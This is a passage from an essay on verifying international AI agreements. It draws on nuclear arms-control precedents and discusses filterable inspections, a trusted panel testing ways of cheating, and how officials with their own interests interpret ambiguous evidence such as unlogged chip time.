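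The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a historical counterexample. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options towards the end of the Cold War and eventually made the treaty possible. The X-rays at the factory gate, for example, settled one question about a container and revealed little else. This fits Daley's main recommendation, "filterability". Each check should show whether the state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic proofs of which model gave an answer come close to this. Daley admits that it is conjecture whether monitoring of large AI clusters can do the same against a determined state.

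Daley also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test the suggested ways of cheating, under assumptions agreed in advance, and publish its conclusions without the methods. Opponents would then find it harder to present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. The nuclear precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, though an AI version would need to work much faster.

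### Who judges the evidence

Officials have to interpret the evidence from all these methods, and they have interests of their own. Suppose the sensors at A's sites suggest that 3% of the chips' time is missing from the logs. A minister in B who opposed the agreement will see a hidden programme, while one whose region sells equipment to A will blame a calibration error, and both may be sincere.

Before the Iraq war, officials who wanted to invade dismissed inspections that found nothing. In an AI agreement, officials may be more tempted to explain a violation away, because responding would be so expensive. Davidson points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips and expects far stronger resistance to destroying data centres.

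The parties can avoid some disputes by settling questions before anyone has a stake in the answers. Daley's model agreement defines in advance what counts as a serious breach and what follows, starting with modest steps such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation, so that nobody has to prove what is behind a locked door. A government is more likely to respond to a missing 3% by ordering an extra inspection than by ending the agreement, and the inspection might show which minister was right.
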